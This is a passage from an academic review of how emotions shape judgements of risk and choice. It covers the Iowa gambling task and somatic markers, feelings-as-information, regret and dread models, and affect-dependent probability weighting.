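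Slovic's group also says its work supports Zajonc, because in its model affect comes before judgements of risk and benefit and directs them. But a feeling can come before a judgement of risk and still come after recognition. A student has to know what nuclear power is before her images of Chernobyl can affect her answer. In Finucane's second experiment, students also had to read and understand a paragraph, so any feeling it produced came from information. Slovic and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence that affect is not just a response to an earlier analytic evaluation. Lazarus could have accepted the result without changing his theory. The table compares the three accounts on cases from earlier sections.

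| | Zajonc's affective primacy | The affect heuristic | The risk-as-feelings hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polygon seen before but not recognised | People like it more because they have seen it, without knowing that they have | The liking could guide a choice between shapes, but there is no risk or benefit to judge | Does not apply, because nothing is at stake |
| A fear of flying | Fits the idea that feeling and thought are partly separate, but the traveller has identified the plane | The bad feeling should make flying seem more dangerous and less useful | The traveller can think flying safe, be terrified and take the car |
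| An opinion of nuclear power | People may dislike it first and find their reasons afterwards | Dislike raises the judged risk and lowers the judged benefit | Applies mainly when people feel afraid as they choose, for example whether to live near a reactor |

Fear of flying best shows how the affect heuristic differs from the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. Under the heuristic, a traveller's feeling supplies his estimate of the danger, so the more afraid he is, the more dangerous he should think flying is. A frightened traveller who gives the correct odds is an exception, unless he has memorised the odds without believing them. Researchers could ask many travellers how afraid they are, how likely they think a crash is and whether they will fly. If fear no longer predicted who flies once the researchers controlled for the estimates, the heuristic would be enough to explain the travellers' choices.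 If fearful travellers stayed at home more often than calm ones with the same estimate, feeling would be affecting behaviour directly, as the risk-as-feelings hypothesis claims, provided that the survey measured the estimates well.

Even when feeling has influenced a judgement of risk, that judgement may also have little effect on behaviour. Watson and colleagues asked people how risky and how beneficial they thought illegal downloading was, and two months later asked how much they had done. People who saw more benefit in it had downloaded more, but those who expected a higher chance of being caught or a harsher punishment had downloaded about as much as everyone else.

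## Whether feelings carry useful information about options

A traveller's fear of a flight could be a good guide to its danger if he would be less afraid of a safer flight.

Suppose a man looks round a house and feels uneasy. If a faint smell of damp is making him uneasy, his feeling is integral affect, which means that the option he is judging has caused it. If he is uneasy because he quarrelled with his brother that morning, it is incidental affect. He would have brought the quarrel into any house, so his unease is no evidence about this one. In terms of probability:

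odds that the house is bad, given unease = prior odds × P(unease | bad house) / P(unease | good house)

If someone viewing houses feels uneasy in 60 per cent of bad ones and 20 per cent of good ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and his unease should triple the odds that a house is bad. Unease left over from a quarrel is equally likely in both kinds of house, so it should not change the odds. Often he will not know the source of his unease. If something unrelated also makes him uneasy on half of all days, he will feel uneasy in 80 per cent of bad houses and 60 per cent of good ones, and the ratio drops to 1.33.

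Integral affect can also be uninformative. A nervous traveller is afraid of the plane itself, but he would be about as afraid on the safest airline as on the most dangerous one, so his fear does not help him tell them apart.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is an account of how people's feelings could come to track the quality of their options. When an action turns out badly, the person reacts with bodily changes, such as a racing heart. When he later considers the same action, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, helps to revive that bodily state, or the brain simulates it without the body changing. This state marks the option as bad, and he thinks carefully only about the options that still look promising. Damasio thought markers could work with or without the person's awareness, as Dunn,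 Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) explain in their critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*.

Damasio developed the idea from patients such as EVR, who lost this region on both sides of the brain because of a tumour and afterwards kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce EVR's difficulty in the laboratory.

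In the Iowa gambling task, the experimenter lends the player $2,000 in play money and sets out four decks that look the same. The player turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, but some also lose the player money. The experimenter tells the player that some decks are worse than others, but doesn't reveal which ones or that the game will end after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
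|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In 1994 Bechara's team compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial region with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, C and D, while the patients kept preferring the bad decks, A and B. Two years later the team measured skin conductance. Healthy players began to sweat more just before drawing from a bad deck than before drawing from a good one. The patients did not, although their skin did respond after they won or lost.

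Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then tested whether this reaction came before the players understood the game. They interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. They reported that healthy players were sweating before bad draws and had begun to favour the good decks while they still could not say which decks were good. Three of the ten healthy players never worked out the game but still played well, while half of the patients worked it out and still played badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious feeling guides people before knowledge does, and that knowledge may not be enough without it.

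### How much the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that players knew as little as they seemed to. The Iowa team had asked players to tell everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such open questions, especially hunches they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland had 20 students play the game and, at the same intervals as the Iowa team, asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average payoff, and name the deck they would choose if they could draw from only one.

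Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if the deck was one of the two that had paid that player best so far. They did this because the cards in each deck come in a fixed order, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. The first nine cards of deck B all win $100, and the loss of $1,250 comes on the tenth.

When first questioned, after 20 cards, most of the students could name one of their two best decks. They identified good decks more reliably than they drew from them, perhaps because they were still exploring. Only two students ever played well while giving wrong figures for the decks. One seemed to play at random, and the other could explain why she preferred her decks. Another 20 students, who answered the original Iowa questions, played about equally well, so the detailed questions had probably not taught the first group how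 to win.

These results undermine the claim that players choose well before they know what they are doing. The 1997 evidence for that claim was already weak. Maia and McClelland point out that the early advantage the Iowa team described was not statistically significant. But they concede that a student who can name the best deck when asked may not have used that knowledge when choosing a card. To test this, they suggest having players do a second task that occupies working memory while they play. If players still chose well, they would probably be relying on something other than conscious reasoning.

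In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that markers need not be unconscious, since the hypothesis is that emotional signals help people think. Dunn and colleagues considered this a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from other accounts of choice. They also noted that the students' answers can be interpreted in a way more favourable to Damasio. A player who can say only "this one is bad" may be reporting a feeling about the deck, and may work out the figures when a researcher asks for them.

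### What the sweating measures

The skin response is the only direct sign of a somatic marker in most of these experiments, and researchers disagree about what causes it. In the Iowa game the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses. In 2002 Tomb and co-workers gave the good decks the largest wins and losses instead. Players then chose the good decks and sweated more before drawing from them, as we would expect if people sweat when the stakes are high. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive. That is possible, but a player who sweats before both very good and very bad draws needs another signal to tell them apart, and Maia and McClelland noted that nobody had found one.

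Crone and co-workers divided 96 students into thirds by how well they played a version of the game. Only the best third sweated more before bad draws than before good ones. The middle third had also learned to prefer the good decks, apparently without the help of this response. In a simplified game for rhesus monkeys, the response came after the animals had chosen, while they waited for their reward.

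*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined results from healthy players. Across 15 studies with 1,147 people, those with stronger anticipatory responses played somewhat better. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in performance. Eight studies compared responses before bad and good draws. They differed in the direction Damasio predicted, but the effect was very small (0.10), and studies that found no effect had probably gone unpublished. The two studies with large effects, above 0.7, had 12 players each, while the largest study, with 445 players, found an effect of 0.09.

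Most of these studies average a player's responses over the whole game, so they cannot show whether a reaction before a particular card affected that choice. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, reanalysed 4,900 individual draws by 49 players. When a player's response was one standard deviation above their own average, the odds that the next card would come from a risky deck were 14 per cent higher. The effect was mostly confined to the first 30 cards.

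If players were heeding a warning, those odds should have gone down. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that players react to a risky deck early in the game without yet understanding the reaction, and learn to act on it later. A player may also sweat because she has already decided to gamble. The response builds over the five seconds before the draw, which gives her time to decide first.

If markers record past outcomes, players should also react more strongly to losses than to gains. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two studies with conflicting results. In one, losses produced stronger skin responses than gains, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far the game had progressed. In the other, gains produced the stronger responses.

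### Patients who lose at cards and win at investing

The patients' poor play is better established than the sweating result, since several laboratories have replicated it. The Iowa team explained it as "myopia for the future", an insensitivity to later consequences. Maia and McClelland objected that the game has no later consequences, because any loss comes with the same card that wins $100. Someone who cared only about the next card should still avoid the bad decks.

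Fellows and Farah found that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage could learn which of two options paid, but had trouble switching when the experimenters swapped the payoffs. They thought this made the patients slow to abandon a deck that had started well in the Iowa gambling task. When they reordered the cards so that the bad $100 decks no longer had an early lead, the patients played about as well as healthy people. Damasio could reply that people normally switch because a loss hurts, and that these patients switch late because it does not hurt them enough. But the reordered game shows that the patients can learn to avoid a bad deck if it looks bad from the start.

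The patients avoided a bad deck immediately after a large loss, as healthy players did, but returned to it sooner. Loewenstein and colleagues made the more general point that the patients lost money because the frightening decks in this game are also the bad ones. If the decks with occasional large losses had the higher average payoff, players without fear should do better than everyone else. Loewenstein and colleagues give the real example of employees who keep their retirement savings in bonds or money-market funds because they fear shares, and so give up large returns.

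The Iowa team had come close to testing this in 2000 with a modified game in which the good decks imposed larger losses but paid still larger gains. If the patients had differed from healthy players only in lacking fear, they should have done well, but they still did worse.

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) used a simpler gamble and found the result Loewenstein and colleagues expected. Participants received $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar. Each time they invested, they handed over the dollar and the experimenter tossed a coin. They lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. An invested dollar is worth $1.25 on average, and someone who invests every time has only about a 13 per cent chance of ending with less than the original $20. Fifteen participants had damage to regions involved in emotion (the amygdala, the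 orbitofrontal cortex, or the right insular or somatosensory cortex), and all fifteen had earlier done badly at the Iowa task.

| | Damage to emotion regions (15) | Damage elsewhere (7) | No damage (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7 per cent | 60.7 per cent | 57.6 per cent |
| Rounds after an investment that lost | 85.2 per cent | 37.1 per cent | 40.5 per cent |
| Rounds after an investment that won | 84.0 per cent | 75.0 per cent | 61.7 per cent |
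| Average final sum | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |

The final sums exaggerate the difference between the groups. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so at these investment rates the patients with damaged emotion regions should have ended with about $24.20 and the healthy participants with about $22.90. More than half of the actual $2.90 gap came from luck in the coin tosses. The investment rates are better evidence, and they differ most after a loss.

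All the participants knew the odds, and each coin toss was independent of the last. A healthy participant who felt stung by losing a dollar and sat out the next round was reacting to something that had no bearing on it. In the Iowa game, by contrast, a loss is evidence about the deck, so a player who feels stung and switches decks is learning. This would explain why the same patients did worse in the Iowa game and better in the coin game. Shiv and colleagues point to the same difference, but say they do not know whether the brain handles known and unknown odds differently. They also did not measure emotions, so some healthy participants may have sat out rounds because they believed that losses come in runs.

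### Feelings as information

To learn from a feeling, a person has to connect it with the right thing. In the late 1970s the psychologist Gerald Clore wondered why, if people come to like whoever is present when they are rewarded, they do not all fall in love with the person who pays their wages. He and Norbert Schwarz proposed that people use their feelings as evidence, judging something complicated by how they feel about it. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, adds that people notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings. They tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to, unless something points them to another cause. The theory predicts that they will stop using the feeling as evidence once they trace it to another cause.

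In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) asked 61 students to describe a happy or a sad event from their lives in vivid detail and then rate their satisfaction with life as a whole. The students did this in a small, odd room. Schwarz and Clore told some of them that the room tended to make people feel depressed, and others that it tended to make people feel elated. Sad students who were told the room was depressing were about as satisfied with their lives as students whose mood had not been changed. Sad students who were told it was elating were even less satisfied than other sad students.

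The main rival theory was that a sad mood brings sad memories to mind, and that people then judge their lives by those memories. But all of the sad students had just described a sad event, so the memories alone cannot explain why their judgments depended on what they had heard about the room. The effect appeared only in sad students. Schwarz later suggested that sadness makes people more analytical, and so more likely to ask where a feeling came from.

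In the second, much better known experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They reported being less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from out of town, had first asked about the weather. The experiment had two kinds of weather and three versions of the introduction, so each average came from about 14 people.

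Much larger surveys have not found the effect of weather. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) discusses a study by Feddersen and others that matched about 90,000 answers from Australian households to weather records, and one by Lucas and Lawless with a million Americans. Both found essentially no relation between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Lucas and Lawless also found none when they looked separately at days that were sunnier or cloudier than usual for the season or than the preceding days. This check matters because Schwarz and Clore had picked days when the weather should have had an unusually strong effect on mood, such as the first sunny days after a long grey spell. Their original gap of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale was also implausibly large, exceeding the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed.

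Simonsohn concluded that the weather effect is probably not real, but that this does not refute the theory that people mistake their mood for a judgment of their lives. The surveys did not measure mood or vary whether people were thinking about the weather. If rain hardly changes people's mood, surveys about rain cannot test the theory. The evidence for it has to come from experiments like the one with the room, which had few participants.

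Loewenstein and colleagues also mention an exception to the prediction about discounting. In 1997 Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz found that smiling and scowling faces, flashed too briefly to see, still influenced people's ratings even when people had another explanation for any feelings they noticed. Perhaps affect that faint never becomes a feeling that a person can trace to a source.

Schwarz took the room experiment as evidence against Zajonc because the students had inferred their judgements from their feelings. But Zajonc's claim was about how a liking arises. A person could come to feel uneasy without any inference and then infer from the unease that a house is bad.

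People can also discount a feeling that carries useful information. If a woman feels uneasy about a prospective business partner because he gives evasive answers, but blames the feeling on too much coffee, she disregards evidence about him. Schwarz notes that discounting works the same way whether or not the person has identified the true source of the feeling. If she has little other information, she may also overcorrect and trust the man more than she would have without the unease.

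### Fear, anger and sadness from elsewhere

Emotions with an unrelated cause have also changed people's judgements of risk. In a 1983 experiment, Johnson and Tversky were surprised to find that a newspaper story about a fatal stabbing raised people's estimates for homicide no more than their estimates for natural hazards. If readers had been learning from the story, their estimates for homicide should have risen most. The uniform increase suggests that they judged every danger by how bad they felt.

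Anger is as unpleasant as fear, but in Lerner and Keltner's studies it went with optimism about risk, so a bad mood cannot fully explain the effect. They attribute the difference to how people appraise situations. People usually become afraid when they are uncertain and not in control, and angry when they are sure that someone is to blame, and they carry that view of the world into their next judgement. Pham (2004), in *The Logic of Feeling*, describes a similar result for blame. Someone who is angry about something else tends to blame a missed flight on a terrible taxi driver, while someone who is sad tends to blame the traffic.

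Pham also explains why sad people took more risks than anxious ones in his study with Raghunathan. Sadness usually follows a loss, so a sad person looks for something to replace it. Anxiety usually means that a situation is uncertain, so an anxious person looks for safety. These responses make sense when the decision at hand caused the emotion, but they are mistakes when a film or a story did, because winning a gamble will not replace what a character lost.

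Incidental feelings also affect play in the Iowa game. Simonovic and colleagues describe experiments by Hinson and others in which players held emotional words in memory while choosing cards. Pleasant words improved their choices and unpleasant words made them worse. A recent study with the same game, *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty*, reports that disgust unrelated to the cards interfered with players' decisions.

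The average effect of fear is modest. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 68 samples totaling 9,544 participants. More fearful people took fewer risks and judged risks to be greater, with an average correlation of 0.22. The results varied widely, and effects were larger in people with clinical anxiety and in tasks with tangible stakes such as money. Some studies made people afraid and others measured how fearful they already were, so the figure does not isolate incidental fear. People who are often afraid may have had more reason to be, in which case their caution may rest partly on what they know.

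### The cost of listing reasons

If feelings contain information that people cannot easily put into words, people might judge worse when they explain their preferences. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). Students tasted and rated several strawberry jams, some after writing down why they liked or disliked each one. Those who gave reasons agreed less with a panel of expert tasters than the others did. In a second experiment, students chose college courses, and the choices of those who analysed their reasons or rated every feature of every course matched expert opinion less well.

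Loewenstein and colleagues cite this work as evidence that decisions suffer when people suppress their feelings. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to state. A student may be able to say that a jam is lumpy but not why it tastes good, and then rate it mainly on its lumpiness. Students who rated every feature of the courses seemed to make a different mistake. Almost every course has something for and against it, so the courses came to look more alike to them.

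Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for judging preferences among jams, since a student who likes a jam that the experts dislike has made no error. In 1993, Wilson and others used a better standard, which was how pleased students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Students who had first thought about their reasons chose different kinds of poster from the other students, and were less pleased with them three weeks later. Phoebe Ellsworth may have avoided this risk when she abandoned her balance sheet and looked for pluses to put on the other side.

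Later experiments used questions with right answers. In 1999 Halberstadt and Levine asked basketball fans to predict the winners of tournament games, and those who analysed their reasons predicted fewer correctly. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), McMackin and Slovic found that people who gave reasons were worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. So whether giving reasons helps seems to depend on whether people can put into words the steps that lead to the answer.

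None of these experiments measured feeling. The fans who gave no reasons may have predicted better because they felt more confident about the stronger team, or because they weighed many facts about both teams that they would have struggled to list.

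## Formal models of choice that include feelings

An economist who accepts that fear kept the traveller off the plane still has to decide how to include it in a model of choice. The fear could be an outcome the traveller foresees, like the fare, or something he suffers while he waits and would pay to end. It could make him give a tiny probability too much weight. Or it could come from a second mental system that competes with the one that calculates.

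### Regret as an outcome

David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in 1982. They assumed that people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them, and that they foresee this comparison when they choose. Suppose that in state of the world i, which has probability pᵢ, option A leads to outcome xᵢ and option B to outcome yᵢ. The value of taking A and turning down B is then

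V(A over B) = Σ pᵢ [u(xᵢ) + R(u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ))]

The term R is negative when B would have turned out better, which is regret, and positive when A turned out better, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. If R is always zero, the formula reduces to expected utility. The theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility when large regrets hurt disproportionately, so that missing out on $20 is more than twice as bad as missing out on $10.

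Suppose the roll of a die decides what three tickets pay.

| Ticket | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| B | $10 | $30 | $20 |
| C | $20 | $10 | $30 |

Tickets A, B and C each have an equal chance of paying $10, $20 or $30, so expected utility theory ranks them equally. Suppose a woman values outcomes at their dollar amounts and feels no rejoicing, but subtracts 2 for regret when the other ticket would have paid $10 more and 8 when it would have paid $20 more. Choosing between A and B, she values A at (30 + 18 + 8) / 3 = 18.7 and B at (2 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 17.3, so she takes A. By the same arithmetic, she takes B over C and C over A.

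Her preferences are intransitive: she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer could charge her 50 cents each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, leaving her with her original ticket and $1.50 poorer. Loomes and Sugden did not think such choices irrational. In their view, having A after turning down B is a different experience from having A after turning down C, so she need not rank the tickets in a single order.

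In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, Liu and Liu (2025) tested whether thinking about regret makes people cautious. They had 133 students inflate virtual balloons, earning points with each pump but losing the balloon's points if it burst. Half of the students first described a past decision they regretted and imagined how they would feel if they lost everything. These students averaged 6.05 pumps on balloons that did not burst, against 7.29 for students who had described a routine activity. In a later experiment the effect was weaker under time pressure, as one might expect if foreseeing regret takes thought. But the students imagined only the regret of going too far, whereas regret theory also counts the regret of stopping too soon. Recalling a bad decision may also have made them anxious, which would make the experiment a test of present emotion.

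Regret theory does badly with the electric shocks. Suppose that someone can pay m to avoid a probability p of a loss L. If the loss was coming, paying leaves her better off by L − m, and otherwise it leaves her worse off by m. She is indifferent when

p · Q(L − m) = (1 − p) · Q(m)

where Q(d) is how much an advantage of d counts once she has allowed for regret and rejoicing. Let Q(d) be d raised to some power. The prices that Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants gave for avoiding a $20 loss imply a power of about 1.6 when the loss was unlikely and 2.1 when it was nearly certain. Their prices for avoiding the shock fit only if the power is nearly 13, and missing $20 would then be more than 7,000 times as bad as missing $10.

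The theory also leaves out feelings that come from something other than the decision. Fewer of Welch's students agreed to tell a joke after watching *The Shining*, even though the film gave them no new reason to regret telling one.

### Dread as a present cost

In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a model in which people care about what they feel before an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. For a single bad outcome with probability p and cost L, a simple version is

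V = −pL − D(p)

where D(p) is the dread a person feels while she waits. Her dread depends on what she believes now, so news can make her feel better or worse even if she can do nothing with it.

A woman whose father had Huntington's disease has a 50 per cent chance of having inherited it. If the result of a genetic test would not change any of her plans, expected utility theory implies that she should not care whether she takes it. But suppose she also feels dread, which depends on her probability p of having inherited the disease. If her dread is 100p², she feels 25 units without the test. Taking it gives her an even chance of 100 units or none, an average of 50, so she avoids it. If her dread is 100√p, she feels about 71 units without the test, so she takes it to lower the average to 50.

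The model can therefore explain why people avoid information, but only if their dread has the right shape. Worry as Loewenstein and colleagues describe it is closer to the square-root curve, so the model predicts that someone who worries in this way will want to find out.

People usually prefer to find out early, but in 1996 Ahlbrecht and Weber found that they often prefer to wait when they face a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss. Dread would produce this pattern for losses if it rose steeply with probability near 0 and near 100 per cent and slowly in between. Suppose that dread is 20 at a 5 per cent risk and 80 at a 95 per cent risk, on a scale where certainty is 100. Finding out moves dread to either 0 or 100, which averages 5 in the first case and 95 in the second, so it reduces average dread only when the risk is small. If hope follows the same curve, people will also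 prefer to wait when they have a small chance of a gain.

Counting dread as a harm in itself also helps explain an odd result from 1966. Leventhal and Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer, some more frightening than others. The most frightened visitors were less willing to have a chest X-ray, but they cut down on smoking. Smoking less reduces both the danger and the dread, while an X-ray could make the dread much worse.

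The model can also account for the woman who overpaid for fire insurance after her neighbour's house burned down, if she valued a year without worry at about $300. Hogarth and Kunreuther found something similar in 1995 when they asked people why they bought warranties. People mentioned peace of mind and sleeping well, and did not think about the probability of a breakdown unless the researchers supplied it.

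Welch's first joke experiment is harder to explain. A student who volunteers a week ahead should take the coming week of dread into account. On the day, most of that dread is over, so she should be at least as willing as before. Yet most of the volunteers withdrew. Caplin and Leahy's approach can fit this result if the volunteers failed to foresee how frightened they would be, or cared little about fear that was a week away, but then the mistake or the impatience explains the withdrawal.

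The model also leaves out inner conflict. If the traveller's dread is one more drawback that he has weighed correctly, he should drive and has no reason to reproach himself. But Loewenstein and colleagues note that the economist Thomas Schelling documented the elaborate tactics people use to act against their own fears. These people seem to think their fear is leading them to the wrong choice.

### Emotion and decision weights

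Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, turns probabilities into decision weights with a weighting function, w(p). A common form is

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

Here γ (gamma) measures how sensitive the person is to differences in probability, and δ (delta) raises or lowers the whole curve. If both are 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is 0.5 and δ is still 1, a 1 per cent chance has a weight of 0.09 and a 99 per cent chance a weight of 0.91. The curve is then steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between.

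Kahneman and Tversky used such a curve to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, since it overweights the small chances of a fire and of a jackpot. Theorists often attribute the curve to how people perceive chance, much as they perceive brightness. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that it comes from fear and hope, and predicted that it would be flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends for outcomes that arouse more feeling. Their proposal requires a change to prospect theory, which, like expected utility theory, assumes that the weight of a probability does not depend on the outcome attached to it.

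The prices that their participants named allow a simple calculation. Assume that the price a person will pay to avoid a risk is proportional to its weight, so that price = w(p) × C, where C is what the outcome would cost her if it were certain. Dividing the price at 99 per cent by the price at 1 per cent gives

w(0.99)C / w(0.01)C = w(0.99) / w(0.01)

C cancels when the weight of a 99 per cent chance is divided by the weight of a 1 per cent chance, so the ratio can be calculated without knowing how bad the shock was. The ratio is $18 / $1 = 18 for the $20 loss and $10 / $7, or about 1.4, for the shock. With undistorted probabilities it would be 99 in both cases. If a 99 per cent chance has a weight of 0.95, a 1 per cent chance has a weight of about 0.05 when people may lose $20 and 0.67 when they may get a shock.

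The assumption of proportional prices is not quite right, because people tend to feel the second $10 of a loss less than the first. Raising dollar amounts to the power of 0.88, a standard estimate for prospect theory, lowers the ratios to about 12.7 and 1.37, but the gap between them remains.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, fitted the weighting function to individual people, using the drug and money choices from the affect-gap experiments. For the 42 students who saw the side effects without prices, the average γ was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, and the average δ was 1.72 for money and 5.58 for side effects. The table shows the weights these averages imply.

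| | Weight of a 1 per cent chance | Weight of a 99 per cent chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted probability | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Losing money | 0.15 | 0.94 | 6.1 |
| Side effects | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.8 |

The ratios differ in the direction that Rottenstreich and Hsee predicted. The weight of 0.54 is less trustworthy. Each option in these problems had only one bad outcome, so multiplying all the weights by the same number would not change which option a student preferred. Choices about money were also less sensitive to probability when the sums were more upsetting, with a γ of 0.23 compared with 0.42 for the less upsetting sums. But the more upsetting sums were much larger, typically 200 francs rather than 15, so the size of the stakes could explain the difference.

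Hypothetical side effects may exaggerate the difference, since people who imagine insomnia don't have to experience it. In the experiment in *Money does not stink*, people risked either smelling real unpleasant odours or losing the amounts they would have paid to avoid them. They were less sensitive to probability when they risked the odours. *Beyond Lotteries* combines four data sets from 240 people and finds that prospect theory predicts choices better if the weights can vary with affect, but only for choices that do not involve money.

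*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) explains the curve without emotion. It proposes that the mind represents probabilities more precisely near 0 and 1 than in the middle, so even people who interpret these imprecise signals sensibly end up with distorted estimates. The researchers recovered the predicted pattern of precision both from how people priced lotteries and from how they chose between them. This could explain why there is a curve for money at all, but it would not by itself explain why the curve changes when the loss is a shock or a bad smell, so both explanations may be needed. Rottenstreich and Hsee called the two approaches complementary.

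Some people may not weight probabilities at all. Suter and colleagues tested which rule best described each student's choices. Among students who saw no prices, prospect theory best described 95 per cent when they chose between losses of money, but only 29 per cent when they chose between side effects. In the side-effect choices, another 31 per cent seemed to avoid the worse side effect regardless of the probabilities, and neither rule described the remaining 40 per cent.

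Welch's volunteers withdrew on the day even though neither the probability of embarrassment nor the outcome had changed. Even a perfectly fitted weighting function would not explain this, so something outside the function must have changed.

### A second system

Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, explain behaviour as the result of two processes. Deliberation assesses options in the light of a person's broad goals, while affect includes emotions and other motives such as hunger. Diederich (2023), in *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, sets out their formula for risky choices:

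V = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) + h(W, σ) · M

The sum is ordinary expected utility. M is how strongly affect favours or opposes the option, and h is how much affect influences the person at that moment. This influence falls with W, the strength of willpower, and rises with σ, the other demands on the person's attention.

To calculate M, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by the intensity of the feeling, by an extra factor if the outcome is a loss, and by an affective weight, c + bp. The constant c applies to any possible outcome, however small its probability p. The traveller's chances of dying in the air and on the road are both so small that each has an affective weight of almost exactly c. The greater danger of driving therefore has almost no effect on M, and M is lower for flying because a plane crash is more frightening to imagine.

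The formula is equivalent to a story in which deliberation is in charge but has to pay to overrule affect. Let M* be the value of M for the option that affect likes best. Taking a different option costs h(M* − M), and deliberation chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) − h(M* − M)

M* is the same whichever option the person takes, so this formula ranks the options exactly as the first one does.

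Suppose a traveller favours flying over driving by 6 points when he deliberates, but his feelings favour driving by 20 points. Overruling his fear takes effort equivalent to 20h points, where h measures how hard it is to overrule feelings, so he flies only if h is below 0.3. He flies if he is rested and h is 0.2, but drives if he is exhausted and h is 0.5, even though his estimate of the danger is the same.

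*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) uses the same kind of cost to explain why distance in time matters. A dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. If she will eat at once, she takes the smoothie as long as a parameter for the cost of control is no higher than 2. If she will eat tomorrow, and the delay halves the donut's appeal to her impulsive side but takes only a tenth off the smoothie's value to her deliberate side, the limit rises to 3.6. She therefore chooses the smoothie over a wider range of control costs when she decides a day ahead. Welch's volunteers fit this pattern if their fear of telling the joke was faint a week ahead and strong on the day.

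The model can explain many choices partly because it leaves much undefined. Diederich points out that Bhatia and colleagues did not specify the form of h. Unless someone measures willpower and distraction separately, a theorist can explain any surprising choice afterwards by saying that affect was strong. The model also takes the intensity of the fear as given, so it does not explain why planes frighten the traveller more than cars do.

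### Telling a second system from distorted weights

The prices for avoiding shocks cannot show which of these models is right. In the two-system formula, deliberation weights the utility of a single loss by p, and affect adds further weight. If affect ignores probability (b = 0), the total weight is p + K, where K grows with the intensity of the feeling and with h. A K of 0.05 gives the ratio of 18 for the $20 loss, and a K of 2.3 gives the ratio of 1.4 for the shock. Someone who deliberates with accurate probabilities but has a strong feeling about shocks will therefore name the same prices as someone whose weighting function is flat.

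To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to change the influence of affect while keeping the options the same, for example by having people remember a long number while they name their prices. If this doubled h, K would double too, and the ratio would fall from 18 to about 10 for the $20 loss and from 1.4 to 1.2 for the shock. If the weights instead depended only on the probability and the outcome, the ratios would stay the same.

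The price people would pay to avoid a shock that is certain to happen would be even more informative. Prospect theory gives a certain outcome a weight of 1, however frightening it is, so distraction should change the price only if it makes the shock itself seem worse. In the two-system model, fear makes even a certain shock worse, so distracted people should pay more to avoid it.

The nearest evidence is discouraging for the two-system model. *No Effect of Ego Depletion on Risk Taking* reports three studies in which people first did a task meant to exhaust their self-control. The model predicts that they would then be more cautious about gains, bolder about losses and more loss-averse, but none of these changes appeared. However, psychologists dispute whether such tasks exhaust self-control, and if they don't, we can learn little about willpower from this result. There is better evidence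 that self-control has a cost. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* found that people who tend to avoid mentally demanding tasks also have weaker self-control. But this correlation between people does not show that they incur the cost when deciding about a risk.

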